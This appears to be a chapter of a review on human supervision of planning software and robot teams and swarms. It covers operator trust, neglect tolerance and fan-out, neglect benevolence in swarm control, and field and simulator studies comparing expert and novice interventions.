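Operators who trust a planner too little are likely to overrule more of its correct decisions, and those who trust it too much are likely to catch fewer of its errors. The same change in trust can therefore improve or worsen a mission, depending on how good the planner is and how much the operator already trusted it.

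Training that raises every operator's trust in the planner could help sceptics but harm gamers. The link found in 2010 between negative attitudes and poor performance might suggest that operators should trust the planner more, but in Clare's later experiment, described above, gamers did better when encouraged to trust it less.

About 35% of participants in the 2010 study said the planner frustrated them. Some didn't understand what it was doing, while others understood but disagreed with it. One wrote that "automation [is] not very smart, [and] doesn't have same priorities I do". An explanation might satisfy the first group but would only confirm the second group's complaint. Clare describes a study by Hanson and colleagues in which operators who planned drone routes with an algorithm wanted to know the reasons for its recommendations. The operators also thought in terms of tactical goals,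 not numerical scores, so Hanson and colleagues suggested letting people tell the algorithm their goals.

#### Letting operators set the objectives

Clare built such a tool for the drone simulator and tested it with 30 people. One version of the planner had fixed priorities. A second, described earlier, let the operator choose one priority at a time, and a third let them choose any combination, weighted equally. Participants flew one mission with constant rules of engagement and another in which the rules changed.

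Clare and colleagues report that, in the experiment, choosing several priorities improved operators' situation awareness, left them more spare mental capacity and led to fewer interventions, but did not significantly change mission performance. The single-priority version helped with individual goals, such as finding new targets, but some operators using it broke the rules of engagement, for example by destroying a target without permission.

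"Fewer interventions" here means that operators changed the planner's priorities less often, not that they rejected or edited fewer plans. An operator who cares about both area and fuel can tick both boxes once in the third version, but has to switch back and forth in the second. Part of the reduction therefore comes from the design of the control. The planner with fixed priorities can't be compared on this measure, because its operators couldn't change priorities.

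Even a real drop in overrides would not by itself be an improvement. By the break-even rule, a supervisor who steps in half as often on both good and bad decisions has half the effect, whether helpful or harmful. Fewer interventions help if the ones avoided were mostly harmful, or if the operator uses the time for something better. Spare capacity is useful if a drone fails or a second emergency begins, but operators have little chance to use it in a calm ten-minute test mission.

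A lower workload with the same performance can still be a good result. Clare describes a missile-planning study by Bruni and Cummings in which operators could rank the criteria that a search algorithm used. They performed no better than with a more manual tool, but needed significantly fewer steps. A designer could reasonably prefer the ranking tool, as long as the two tools really perform equally well and the study wasn't just too small to detect a difference. Clare's own experiment had 30 participants, so it could have missed a moderate loss or gain in performance.

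### Handing the decision to the machine

Instead of discouraging people from overruling a planner, a designer could give it the decision outright. Many would expect workers to resent this. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, tested it with a small assembly task in which a participant, a robot and a human assistant fetched parts and built a Lego model. The robot always decided the order of the tasks. What varied was who assigned them:

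- The participant assigned every task.
- The participant chose their own tasks, and the robot assigned the others.
- The robot assigned every task.

Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues preferred to leave all the assignments to the robot. The researchers had expected them to like the middle option best, because it gave them some control without the burden of scheduling everyone. The robot also did better than people at assigning either some or all of the tasks. The more authority participants had, the less smoothly the team worked and the less they wanted to work with the robot again.

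People tended to give themselves too much of the work, which may explain why their schedules were worse. They did this more with a robot colleague than in an all-human team. A supervisor who doubts the robot, or likes to be useful, may take on tasks that the robot could have done while the supervisor did other work.

The set-up favoured the robot. Everyone knew the full list of tasks, and computers are good at finding schedules that meet fixed time limits. The team's efficiency score included the time taken to make the schedule, and a person could hardly match the robot's speed. Participants also had no private information, such as knowing that a colleague had a sore back. In other work that Gombolay and colleagues cite, veteran operators using rules of thumb produced better plans than optimisation algorithms did.

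The experiment also compares ways of dividing the work, so it doesn't measure the value of overriding. A robot that assigns all tasks while a person can still object could do better or worse than any of the three arrangements. People who are happy to let a robot schedule the assembly of a Lego kit may feel differently after a robot has scheduled their own job for six months.

### How operators judge their own contribution

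Supervisors would find it easier to hold back if they could tell when their interventions helped, but their own impressions aren't a reliable guide. In Clare's experiment, operators rated their performance and confidence highest when they could set several priorities, though the missions didn't go significantly better. In the small experiment by Forest and colleagues, participants gave the highest rating to the version with the most control over the algorithm's priorities and trusted its solutions more, but a version without that control produced the best-scoring plans.

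These ratings show that an operator's satisfaction can rise without any measurable improvement in the mission, so it can't replace a comparison with the machine working alone. The operators were not necessarily deceiving themselves. They may have valued goals that the score left out, or liked a tool because it was easier to use.

The drone simulator showed operators a small graph as they worked, with the planner's predicted score in red and the actual score in blue. Hart explains that when the blue line rose above the red one, the operator had changed the plan in a way that worked better than the planner had predicted. An operator who watched the graph could in principle learn which changes were worth making.

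However, the red line was only a forecast of how the planner would have done without the operator. If the forecast was too pessimistic, or a target happened to turn up early, an operator could beat it without contributing anything. The planner also calculated both scores from its own formula. An operator who rightly gave up some area coverage to protect something the formula left out would see the blue line fall, and might learn to stop making useful corrections.

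## When to intervene: the cost and the benefit of waiting

A correct intervention can still come at the wrong moment. Researchers who study robot teams have found reasons both to avoid delay and to allow it. A robot working alone will eventually run into trouble, and the longer it then waits for its supervisor, the more the mission suffers. But robots that coordinate among themselves may still be adjusting to the last command, and sending a new one too soon can disrupt them. How quickly a supervisor should intervene therefore depends on what the robots do in the meantime.

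### Robots that get worse when left alone

Neglect tolerance is how long a machine can go without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Engineers measure it as neglect time and pair it with interaction time, the average time a person needs to get the machine working properly again.

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain how Olsen and Wood used these two times to estimate fan-out, the number of identical robots one person can control:

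fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works well for 120 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention (its interaction time), the operator can help four others while it works. The fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can manage, is therefore 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise it to nine.

As Nehme and Cummings point out, this estimate assumes that requests come one at a time, that the operator never sits idle while a vehicle needs help, and that attention always goes to the right vehicle. Real robots get stuck at irregular times, so in the next table both times have the same averages but vary randomly, as in simple queueing models. The table also assumes that a robot does no useful work while it waits for the operator or receives help.

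| Robots | Average wait for the operator | Share of time each robot works properly | Average number working at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 80% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 14 seconds | 73% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 24 seconds | 69% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 37 seconds | 64% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 98 seconds | 48% | 3.9 |

The operator takes 30 seconds to restart a robot, and each robot runs for 120 seconds before it needs help again. In a team of five, a robot waits longer for the operator than the restart takes. The average number of robots working cannot exceed four, however large the team, so going from five robots to eight adds less than one working robot on average.

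#### Correcting the estimate for waiting

Nehme and Cummings give a corrected formula that takes waiting into account:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + time in the queue + time unnoticed) + 1

A vehicle waits in the queue when the operator is busy with another one. It also waits when the operator doesn't notice that it needs help, which caused most of the waiting in the drone study by Mitchell and colleagues. The interaction time already includes the time a vehicle sits idle while the operator works on its problem, for example by planning a new route.

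In the example, a queueing time of 37 seconds lowers the estimate from 5 robots to 2.8. But that is the wait in a team of five, and a smaller team would wait less. With the wait for a team of four, the formula gives 3.2, so four robots are too many. With the wait for three, it gives 3.7, so by this estimate three is the most the operator can handle. If the operator also took 30 seconds to notice each stopped robot, the limit would drop to two.

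Neither formula measures how well the mission goes. A team of three robots may stay busy and still leave most of the area unsearched, while a team of eight may find more even though its robots spend time waiting. Nehme and Cummings describe another approach, by Cummings and colleagues, which adds the cost of missed targets to the cost of operating the drones to find the team size with the lowest total. An eighth robot that is idle half the time may be worth having if it is cheap, but probably not if it is expensive, like a helicopter.

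#### Which robot to help next

Average times also don't show how an operator divides attention. Crandall and Cummings therefore model switching time, which is how long the operator takes to turn to the next vehicle, and selection strategy, which is how likely the operator is to choose each vehicle. Their simulation draws a switching time, lets all the vehicles continue for that long, picks one for the operator to help, and then repeats.

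The choices can depend on how much of the mission has passed. This matters in the maze task because a vehicle can safely wait early in the mission but not near the end. Switching time includes both getting oriented and simply watching, so a slow operator and one who is deliberately holding back can look the same in the logs unless we know what the operator intended.

Helping robots in a better order can reduce waiting without making anyone work faster. If one robot needs 10 seconds of help and another needs 60, starting with the shorter job keeps the other robot waiting for 10 seconds, while starting with the longer job keeps the other waiting for 60.

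*Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) describes two experiments in which operators searched for disaster victims with a team of robots and also had to repair robots that failed. In the first experiment, where all the failures were of the same kind, operators repaired robots sooner when a panel showed every failed robot than when the software directed them to the robot that had failed first. Both methods worked better than leaving operators to notice failures themselves.

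The failures in the second experiment took different lengths of time to repair. Operators sent to the shortest repair first fixed robots about as well as those with the panel, and better than those sent to robots in the order they failed. Operators sent to particular robots also missed fewer victims and had a lower mental workload than those with the panel. But scheduling helped less than the researchers had predicted, and Sycara takes the results as evidence that people who choose for themselves switch between tasks efficiently. A scheduler that uses only repair times may send an operator to a robot whose surroundings they have to work out from scratch.

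### Swarms that need time to settle

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that react mainly to their nearest neighbours. Group behaviour such as flocking comes from many small adjustments, without anyone planning each robot's movements, so a command takes time to have its full effect. After a command to change direction, some robots may have turned while others are still heading the old way. If the operator sends another command at this point, the swarm may break apart.

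*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence, the idea that a system may do better if the operator waits before giving the next command. In Sycara's account, the definition first requires specifying how the system moves, the operator's input, the desirable end states and a measure of performance, such as the time taken to reach the goal. A state is neglect benevolent if applying the input in that state gives a worse result than waiting. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

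Nagavalli and colleagues prove that the property exists for a class of linear systems and give an algorithm for calculating the best moment to act. Sycara describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems. In a linear system, the rate of change is a weighted sum of the current state and the input. "Time-invariant" means the weights stay the same, and "stable" means the system settles if left alone.

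#### A one-line illustration

An invented example with a single robot shows why waiting can help. The robot moves along a line according to

dx/dt = −(x − g)

where x is its position and g its goal. Its speed equals its distance from the goal, so it slows down as it approaches. It starts at 0 and heads for g = 2, but the operator now wants it to settle within 0.01 of position 1.

If the operator changes the goal at time s, the robot is |1 − 2e^(−s)| away from position 1. That distance shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each unit of time, so the robot needs another ln(100 × |1 − 2e^(−s)|) units of time, unless it is already close enough. The total time is s plus this amount.

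| Time of the change | Position at that moment | Total time to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.33 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 6.3 |

Waiting helps at first because the old goal is farther away and pulls the robot faster in the right direction. The best moment to switch is just as the robot passes position 1. If the operator waits longer than about 1.1 time units, it would have been better to change the goal at once.

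Sycara notes that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator waits, and the same is true of the robot here. To settle by time 3, it must receive its new goal between about 0.59 and 0.79. An operator who sends the correct command at once will miss the deadline.

The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because a system needs only one neglect-benevolent state to qualify. If the operator wanted the robot at −1 instead of 1, it would be moving the wrong way and every delay would make it arrive later. It would take 4.6 time units to get there if the operator switched at once, and about 6 if the operator switched at time 0.7. Yet the system has neglect-benevolent states for this command, since a robot starting at −5 would pass −1 on its way to 2. The operator therefore has to know whether the robot is already moving toward the new goal.

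#### How long a swarm takes to settle

Sycara shows a simulated mission in which the operator had to redirect a swarm to a new goal. An immediate command split the swarm, and only four robots arrived. When the operator waited, all the robots arrived. In another example, where the swarm had to change formation, the best time for the command was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early.

How long the operator should wait depends partly on how commands spread. Sycara reports a comparison in which robots either recognised a leader's command and passed it on, or treated the leader like any other neighbour and averaged its movement with that of their other neighbours. Passing the command on took 20 rounds, while averaging took 4,000. Averaging coped better with errors, so shortening the wait by having robots pass commands on may make the swarm easier to mislead.

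One operator may have to deal with both kinds of delay. Kolling (2017) points out in the slides *Human-Swarm Interaction* that if an operator divides a swarm into several groups, each group acts like one robot in a team. Suppose a group takes 40 seconds to settle after a command, then works well for 80 seconds before it drifts off course. The operator should leave it alone for at least the first 40 seconds, which are a good time to attend to another group, and return before 120 seconds have passed.

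### An experiment with delayed commands

The term neglect benevolence comes from an experiment on slow communication. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around an open area 100 metres square with 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a scattered swarm could pass over a target without finding it.

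Operators could stop the swarm, give it a direction, or tell the robots to adjust their spacing. Each robot misjudged the commanded direction by a random amount. To correct this, the robots compared directions with their neighbours every two seconds and turned towards the average. Every new direction brought back the errors, so the robots had to agree again.

Each participant completed three missions in random order. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the picture of the swarm took 10 seconds to come back, so participants waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. The remaining mission had the same delay but added a predictive display.

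The display showed a lighter shadow ahead of each robot, marking where a command sent at that moment would reach it if the robot kept its current direction and speed. This helped operators judge where the swarm would be when it received the command, but not how the robots would respond.

| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
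| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With the delay, operators gave about a third fewer commands and the swarm had higher connectivity, a measure of how well the links between neighbouring robots hold it together. Walker and colleagues think this happened because operators waited to see the result of one command before giving the next, which gave the robots time to agree.

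However, the better-connected swarm found fewer targets. The predictive display recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the problem, because the remaining difference from the mission without delay was not statistically significant. With only 21 participants, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the display fully made up for the delay.

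#### Why the support is indirect

The delay made operators wait, which may have helped, but it also gave them an outdated picture, which probably hurt. The experiment can't separate these effects. The predictive display condition comes closest to separating them, because the display made up for some of the missing information while operators still gave few commands. With the display, operators still found one fewer target on average than they did with no delay.

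Operators also differed in how often they followed a new direction with a command to adjust spacing. Frequent spacing commands kept the swarm together but left larger errors in its direction. Operators who rarely adjusted spacing gave the robots more chance to agree on a direction, but covered less ground. Operators using either approach found similar numbers of targets, and a companion paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), calls the two approaches equally successful.

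Sycara later cited this research as showing that delaying human input could improve performance. The results support this for connectivity, but not for the number of targets, which was the purpose of the mission. A more direct test would give every operator a current picture and lock the controls for a few seconds after each command in some missions but not others.

### Learning the best moment

In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) tested whether people can learn when to act. Operators had to redirect a simulated swarm to a new formation while it was still moving into another. The researchers compared the moment each person chose with the calculated best moment.

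People often recognise a group when they see its members move together, as with a flock of birds. Sycara explains that robots changing formation give few such cues, so it is hard to see when they are closest to the path towards the new shape. Nagavalli and colleagues found that participants could learn to approximate the best timing. Participants could do better with displays that showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on.

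People still tended to act too soon. In *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, Li, Nam and colleagues write that responses in the same experiment "almost always precede the optimal time". Kolling's slides report some evidence that trained and expert operators learned to wait, citing a 2016 study by Kapellmann, Salomons and Kolling, *Human-robot swarm interaction with limited situational awareness*.

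An operator who can't identify the best moment to intervene may reasonably act early because the risk is smaller. In the one-line illustration, an operator who changes the goal too soon never needs more than 4.6 time units in total, but the time lost by changing it too late has no upper limit. The tendency to act early could therefore reflect caution as well as impatience, and a better display would help more than advice to be patient.

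Timing can also affect where a swarm ends up. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of Sasanka Nagavalli's doctoral thesis describes an adversarial setting in which some robots updated their positions at different times from the rest. Changing only the timing of these updates could shift the point on which the whole swarm agreed, so a badly timed input may change where a swarm ends up as well as slow it down.

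#### Help with timing

Nagavalli and colleagues suggested in 2014 that software could calculate the best moment for the operator to intervene. Li and colleagues tested a related tool with 21 people, who guided ten simulated robots past obstacles to a goal. Participants planned a sequence of behaviours, such as "flock east" or "move towards each other", and set how long each would last. Eleven of them could enter only the durations and let an algorithm choose the best behaviours for those durations.

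Access to the tool did not significantly change the average path length or the time taken. Participants with the tool used it for only about a quarter of their sequences and rated the system slightly less usable than the group without it did, though the difference could be due to chance. The algorithm took up to eight seconds to respond. If the durations were too short to reach the goal, the algorithm moved the robots as close to it as possible, which could leave them stuck behind an obstacle.

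People who frequently used the tool found shorter paths. But they had chosen to use it frequently, so they may just have been better at planning. Li and colleagues say these users had developed effective strategies, such as starting with a few durations and gradually adding more.

The tool also chose only the order of behaviours and left users to decide how long each one should last, which people find hard. Those durations determined when the swarm switched, so this experiment provides little evidence on whether a tool that calculates the best moment to switch would help. Nagavalli's thesis includes a later algorithm that finds both the order and the durations, but only for behaviours in which the robots move towards agreement.

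### Human control compared with autonomous swarms

If people often give commands too soon, a swarm might do better without them. In the 2013 paper *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared 32 human operators with autonomous swarms of 50 to 200 simulated robots. The robots collected information from targets that appeared at random and relayed it through one another. They had to spread out to find targets but stay close enough to communicate.

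In open areas, even a simple autonomous swarm outperformed the human operators. Obstacles made that swarm perform much worse, while the operators did about as well as on simpler maps. The operators changed how they used the available behaviours to suit the layout, which the simple program couldn't do. But on every map, programs designed specifically for the task outperformed the human-controlled swarms.

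In this comparison, the operators directed the robots themselves rather than supervising the autonomous foraging program and correcting it occasionally. The results suggest that people can help where a program's assumptions fail, but they don't show how much a supervisor would add by intervening only in those cases. Kolling and colleagues identify combining advanced autonomy with strategic interventions as an open problem.

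They also compared two ways of giving commands, which place different demands on timing. With selection control, operators picked a group of robots on the screen and gave it a new behaviour. To steer robots around an obstacle, they had to select each group as it arrived. With beacon control, operators placed a marker that changed the behaviour of any robot within range. The marker stayed until they removed it, so a robot could receive the right instruction whenever it arrived.

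Selection control generally worked better than beacons and scaled better to larger swarms, and Kolling's slides describe beacons as harder to use. A beacon saves the operator from timing each command, which might help people who struggle with timing, but it also redirects any robots that pass by, including ones already doing something useful.

#### Where a swarm could use help

In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) tested an autonomous swarm in ten simulated environments, with 30 trials in each. The swarm's 100 robots chose a new base the way honeybees choose a nest. They explored, returned to the hive, and recruited others to the sites they found, and better sites attracted more visits.

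In eight of the ten environments, between 58% and 99.5% of the robots settled at the best site. In the other two, only 8.8% and 3.3% did. Those two environments each had an acceptable site near the hive and a better one farther away, near traps and obstacles, and most robots settled at the nearer site. An operator who knew about the better site could help most there. In several of the other environments, no robots chose a wrong site, but up to 40% fell into traps, so the operator would do more good by warning robots about the traps.

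Such help has to arrive early. Once most robots are recruiting one another to a site, few are still exploring for a better one, so an operator who waits to see what the swarm chooses may act too late. In the formation task, by contrast, people tended to act before the swarm was ready.

#### Limiting the effect of a command

Designers could limit how strongly each command affects the swarm instead of teaching operators when to hold back. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) tested this with a similar swarm and two kinds of beacon. Exploring robots that came near a weak beacon had an 80% chance of being attracted to it. A strong beacon attracted them in the same way, but also sent out some robots waiting at the hive and made those robots ignore sites elsewhere.

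In one simulation, a stubborn operator kept directing the swarm to one site, whatever its quality. The operator could make the swarm choose any site with the strong beacon, but with the weak beacon the swarm more often chose the best site despite the bad advice. In another simulation, the operator sent robots towards a good site without knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with the weak beacon and at least 80% with the strong one.

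The weak beacon has most of its effect early in the mission because it acts only on robots that are still exploring. A late weak-beacon command can therefore do little harm or good. If the operator learns near the end that the chosen site is about to flood, only the strong beacon is likely to redirect the swarm in time.

These figures come from simulated operators who never changed their minds. Ashcraft (2019), in *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, a thesis on the same project, reports that the software seemed to succeed at moderating influence with simulated input but failed with real people. Someone who sees a command having little effect may repeat it, and a limit on each command would then do little to protect the swarm.

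## How the operator's skill changes the result

A limit on commands that works with simulated operators can fail with real ones, partly because people differ in what they know about the machine and how they react to it. Two linked studies from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, show how much these differences can matter. CSIRO's team tied for the top score in the underground competition and came second on the tie-break. One study measured what two of the team's most experienced operators added in the field. The other had people ranging from novices to experienced users operate a simulated robot running the same software.

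### Two experts in the field

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* is the field study of outdoor search missions described earlier. Its two operators had each completed about 100 runs and had at least two years of experience with the system. Over three days they ran twelve 30-minute missions at a test site in Brisbane, where the researchers moved fences and barrels each day to make new passages and dead ends. Each course had 16 hidden objects. Most teams had two tracked robots and one Spot, a four-legged robot.

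The supervised teams found 90 objects, compared with 81 for the autonomous teams. They also covered 11.2% more area (17,714 square metres, up from 15,937) and travelled 13.6% farther (9,455 metres, up from 8,324). The paper reports these gains as 10.56% and 12.71% because it divides each difference by the mean of the two teams' figures.

The paper also lists every find, so it is possible to see where the extra objects came from.

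| Missions | Course | Operator | Found with interventions | Found without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 79, but the published total is 81. The published total may include two objects in mission 8 that the operator classified after time ran out.

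In three of the six pairs, the operator added no finds. Seven of the 11 extra objects came from missions 5 and 6, where a new obstacle left only a narrow gap into part of the course. In mission 6, a robot squeezed through the gap and then stopped exploring because its software generated no further task. The operator, who could only watch, said afterwards that the robot just needed someone to drive it a little further or give it a couple of waypoints. Excluding missions 5 and 6, the supervised teams found 76 of 80 objects and the robots alone found 72. Most of the measured benefit of two expert supervisors therefore depended on one bottleneck, which a software update might remove.

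#### What the experts did

The operators rarely steered the robots. For 70% of the time in supervised missions, the operator assigned tasks or marked areas to explore first and the robots handled the rest, which the researchers call directed autonomy. For another 12% of the time, the robots ran without any direction.

The operators drove very little by either of the paper's figures for manual control. One is an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per mission, reported as 7.6% of mission time, and the other is 1.25%. Two minutes and three seconds is 6.8% of half an hour, or about 2% if the time of all the robots is counted, so neither result matches the published percentages.

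Operators mostly intervened to save time or to send robots where they expected to find more objects. They also freed robots from tight spaces, steered them away from dangerous ground and sent a second robot along as a backup. In mission 1, an operator worked out the position of an object that the robot had detected but not located properly, and he doubted that the team could have scored it otherwise. Operators weren't allowed to make such corrections in the autonomous missions, so part of the gain may come from better reports rather than better exploration.

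The researchers had earlier examined the logs of four one-hour runs in a natural cave. Operators drove the robots by hand for a total of 8.65 minutes, or 3.6% of the time, mainly to reach new areas, which led to two additional finds. All four runs still ended with the same score. This encouraged the researchers to test whether the robots needed an operator at all.

#### What the interventions cost

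Supervising operators took longer to open a new detection, and then took another 1 minute 41 seconds on average to submit it, compared with 31 seconds when they could only watch. The researchers hadn't asked them to report quickly, but the delays could matter in a rescue. In mission 1, a robot on the supervised team detected the mannequin that stood for a survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't report it until 13 minutes 50 seconds into the mission. In mission 2, when the operator could only watch, the robots took more than four minutes to find the same mannequin, but the operator reported it 7 minutes 44 seconds into the mission.

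In the final pair of missions, both teams found all 16 objects, and the robots alone finished about four minutes sooner. The operator agreed that they had probably covered the course faster than he had.

The researchers counted two safety events in the supervised missions and three in the autonomous ones, which is too few to support a conclusion. They present this as a 34% lower rate under supervision, but one more fall in a supervised mission would have made the totals equal.

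#### What even experts misjudge

After 100 runs, the operators were still learning what the robots could do. In mission 8, one operator was sure that the paths the robots chose would leave too little time to cover the course, but they covered it. His new rule was to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". He also recalled an earlier cave run in which operators lost confidence in the robots and took control, causing the robots to roll over and damage their hardware. Even an experienced operator can thus do harm by intervening in a situation that the machine might have handled.

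Skill also varied from one day to the next. One operator said he felt more inclined to step in when trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood, though he wasn't sure whether the mood or a harder course was responsible. Another said he switched to manual control near the end of a mission out of "panic".

#### How far the field results reach

The study had only two operators, too few to estimate how much an average supervisor adds. Both men also knew the test site and the kinds of places where the organisers hid objects, which may have made their directions unusually good.

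The supervised mission always came first, which casts more doubt on the reporting times than on the number of finds. An operator who remembered the course still couldn't direct the robots in the second mission. If anything, a supervisor who had already seen the course might have directed them better.

The robots' solo score also depended on an operator confirming their finds. Both operators were experts, so another experiment was needed to test whether someone less skilled would have added anything.

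### Twenty-seven people with one intervention each

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, recruited 27 staff and doctoral students at CSIRO and Monash University. They used questionnaires to class 11 as novices, 11 as intermediates who knew robotics or AI but not this simulator, and five as experienced, with one to five years of using the simulator.

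Each person watched a tracked robot explore four simulated tunnel systems. In each one, they could intervene once, by placing a waypoint for the robot to reach. The robot's movements were a recording up to that moment, so everyone saw exactly the same behaviour. The researchers had built a failure into each scenario:

- In scenario 1, the robot got stuck in a narrow tunnel.
- In scenario 2, it got stuck at a dead end.
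- In scenario 3, it turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a shorter, unexplored one.
- In scenario 4, it struggled on a slope and then got stuck near an obstacle.

The session stopped as soon as the person placed the waypoint. The researchers later continued the simulation from that point and measured how much ground the robot covered, a form of the counterfactual replay described earlier.

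Novices intervened earliest, responding to obvious signs such as a robot that had stopped or come close to a wall. Intermediate and expert operators waited until closer to the built-in failure. One expert said he gave the robot time to explore and intervened only when its route became inefficient.

The groups also differed in how well they set the waypoint, which specifies both a position and the direction the robot should face when it arrives. Most people put it near the robot. Experts tended to point the robot away from the trouble, while novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way, which caused detours and, in scenario 1, sent it into the narrow tunnel where it would get stuck.

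The robot covered significantly more ground after experts or intermediates intervened than it did alone. The experts' robots covered the most. The intermediates' robots pulled ahead at first and then levelled off. Novices' interventions made no clear difference to coverage (p = 0.13), and some reduced it.

#### When the robot alone did best

In scenario 3, the robot without help outperformed all three groups. It made no serious mistake until late in the mission, when it chose the wrong tunnel. Only a few people noticed and corrected that choice. The others had presumably already used their one intervention when the robot didn't need it.

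The design may have encouraged this. Participants knew that they could intervene once in each scenario, and the published analysis implies 108 interventions, four from each of the 27 people, so apparently nobody chose to leave the robot alone. A real supervisor can do that, and anyone who had done so in scenario 3 would have matched the robot's score. A real supervisor can also intervene again, so an early waypoint wouldn't have prevented a correction at the wrong tunnel. The experiment measures the quality of people's first intervention when they expect to make one, which is narrower than how much they add over a mission.

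#### Problems with the statistics

The 27 people each intervened four times, and one person's interventions are likely to resemble each other because someone who is impatient in one tunnel will tend to be impatient in the others. The analysis by Jiang and colleagues appears to treat the 108 interventions as if they came from 108 different people. Its tests have 96 degrees of freedom for error, which is 108 minus the 12 combinations of group and scenario. A comparison of groups should depend mainly on the differences between the 27 people, which leaves only 24 degrees of freedom. The published p-values for expertise, 0.006 for timing and 0.037 for placement, are therefore probably too small.

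The comparison with the unaided robot is weaker still. By the same arithmetic, the robot probably ran alone only once per scenario, or four times in total. With so few runs, a difference between novices and the robot could easily go undetected, so "no significant difference" doesn't establish that novices added nothing. The paper also reports p-values below 0.001 for differences between particular groups, which are hard to reconcile with the p-value of 0.036 from the overall test across all groups.

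The ranking is plausible and agrees with what people did at the controls. But with only five experts, it is more a hypothesis worth testing on a larger group than a measured effect of expertise.

### Knowing when to wait and where to send the robot

Both studies suggest that skilled supervision largely means knowing whether the robot will recover by itself and where to send it if it won't. In terms of the break-even rule, the first helps the operator disturb fewer correct decisions, and the second helps them repair more of the errors they act on.

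Suppose a robot stalls ten times during a mission and frees itself within 20 seconds in seven of them. Each intervention takes the operator 30 seconds. A novice who steps in after five seconds intervenes ten times and spends five minutes doing so. An expert who waits 20 seconds intervenes three times and spends a minute and a half. The expert's waiting delays the robot by 45 seconds in total across the three real failures, but leaves the operator three and a half more minutes for other robots. It also avoids seven interventions that could have sent the robot the wrong way when it would have freed itself.

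Some of this expertise could be taught as a simple rule. One of the intermediates waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot hit a wall because it sometimes recovered on its own in that time. Engineers could work out a better waiting time from old mission logs and give it to every novice on the first day. Even the experts might benefit, since one of them thought the robot would have returned to the most efficient task if he had been more patient. Operators need the same restraint when a swarm shows neglect benevolence, but there the reason is that an early command interrupts robots that are still settling.

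Knowing where to send a robot is harder to reduce to a rule. The operator in mission 6 knew that the robot had to get some way past the obstacle before its software would find new tasks. Operators also had to know what each robot could physically do. A Spot was fast and good in tunnels with many side branches, but it could catch a foot between large rocks and fall, and nobody could stand it up again remotely. General knowledge of robotics doesn't include such details, which may be why the intermediates in the simulator waited about as long as the experts but placed their waypoints less well.

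The experiment can't show whether timing or aim matters more, because novices both acted earlier and aimed worse. Researchers could easily use the recordings to find out, by testing an expert's waypoint and a novice's waypoint at the moment the expert chose and again at the moment the novice chose. If the expert's waypoint worked equally well at both moments, novices would need help choosing waypoints more than advice to wait.

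### Whether confidence is a guide to skill

Supervisors who knew the limits of their judgement could hold back when unsure. Jiang and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10. The experts averaged 6.8, the intermediates 4.2 and the novices 7.0. The novices were about as confident as the experts, but their interventions achieved no more than the robot did alone. The intermediates were much less confident than the novices, even though they did better.

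Only 19 people answered, seven of them novices. The published test statistic of 23.29 doesn't match the reported averages and spreads, which give about 9. That would still be a clear difference between the groups, so the error doesn't change the conclusion. A common explanation for this pattern is that beginners don't yet know what can go wrong, whereas people with some experience know enough to doubt themselves.

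Confidence can still help indicate whether a particular decision is correct. In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had people drive two simulated robots through a narrow gap for six seconds each and choose the one that responded faster to the controls. Participants rated their confidence after each of 100 choices. In the analysis, the researchers paired participants and, whenever a pair disagreed about which of the same two control delays was shorter, took the more confident person's answer. This rule was more accurate than the better member of the pair. Taking the less confident person's answer was worse than picking between the two at random.

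The rule of following the more confident partner worked less well when one partner was much more skilled than the other. Its success also depended on calibration, meaning how consistently people felt more confident about right answers than wrong ones. When both partners had similarly poor calibration, the rule did worse than relying on the better performer. In the tunnel simulator, using the rule would often have meant following a confident novice over a hesitant but more effective intermediate.

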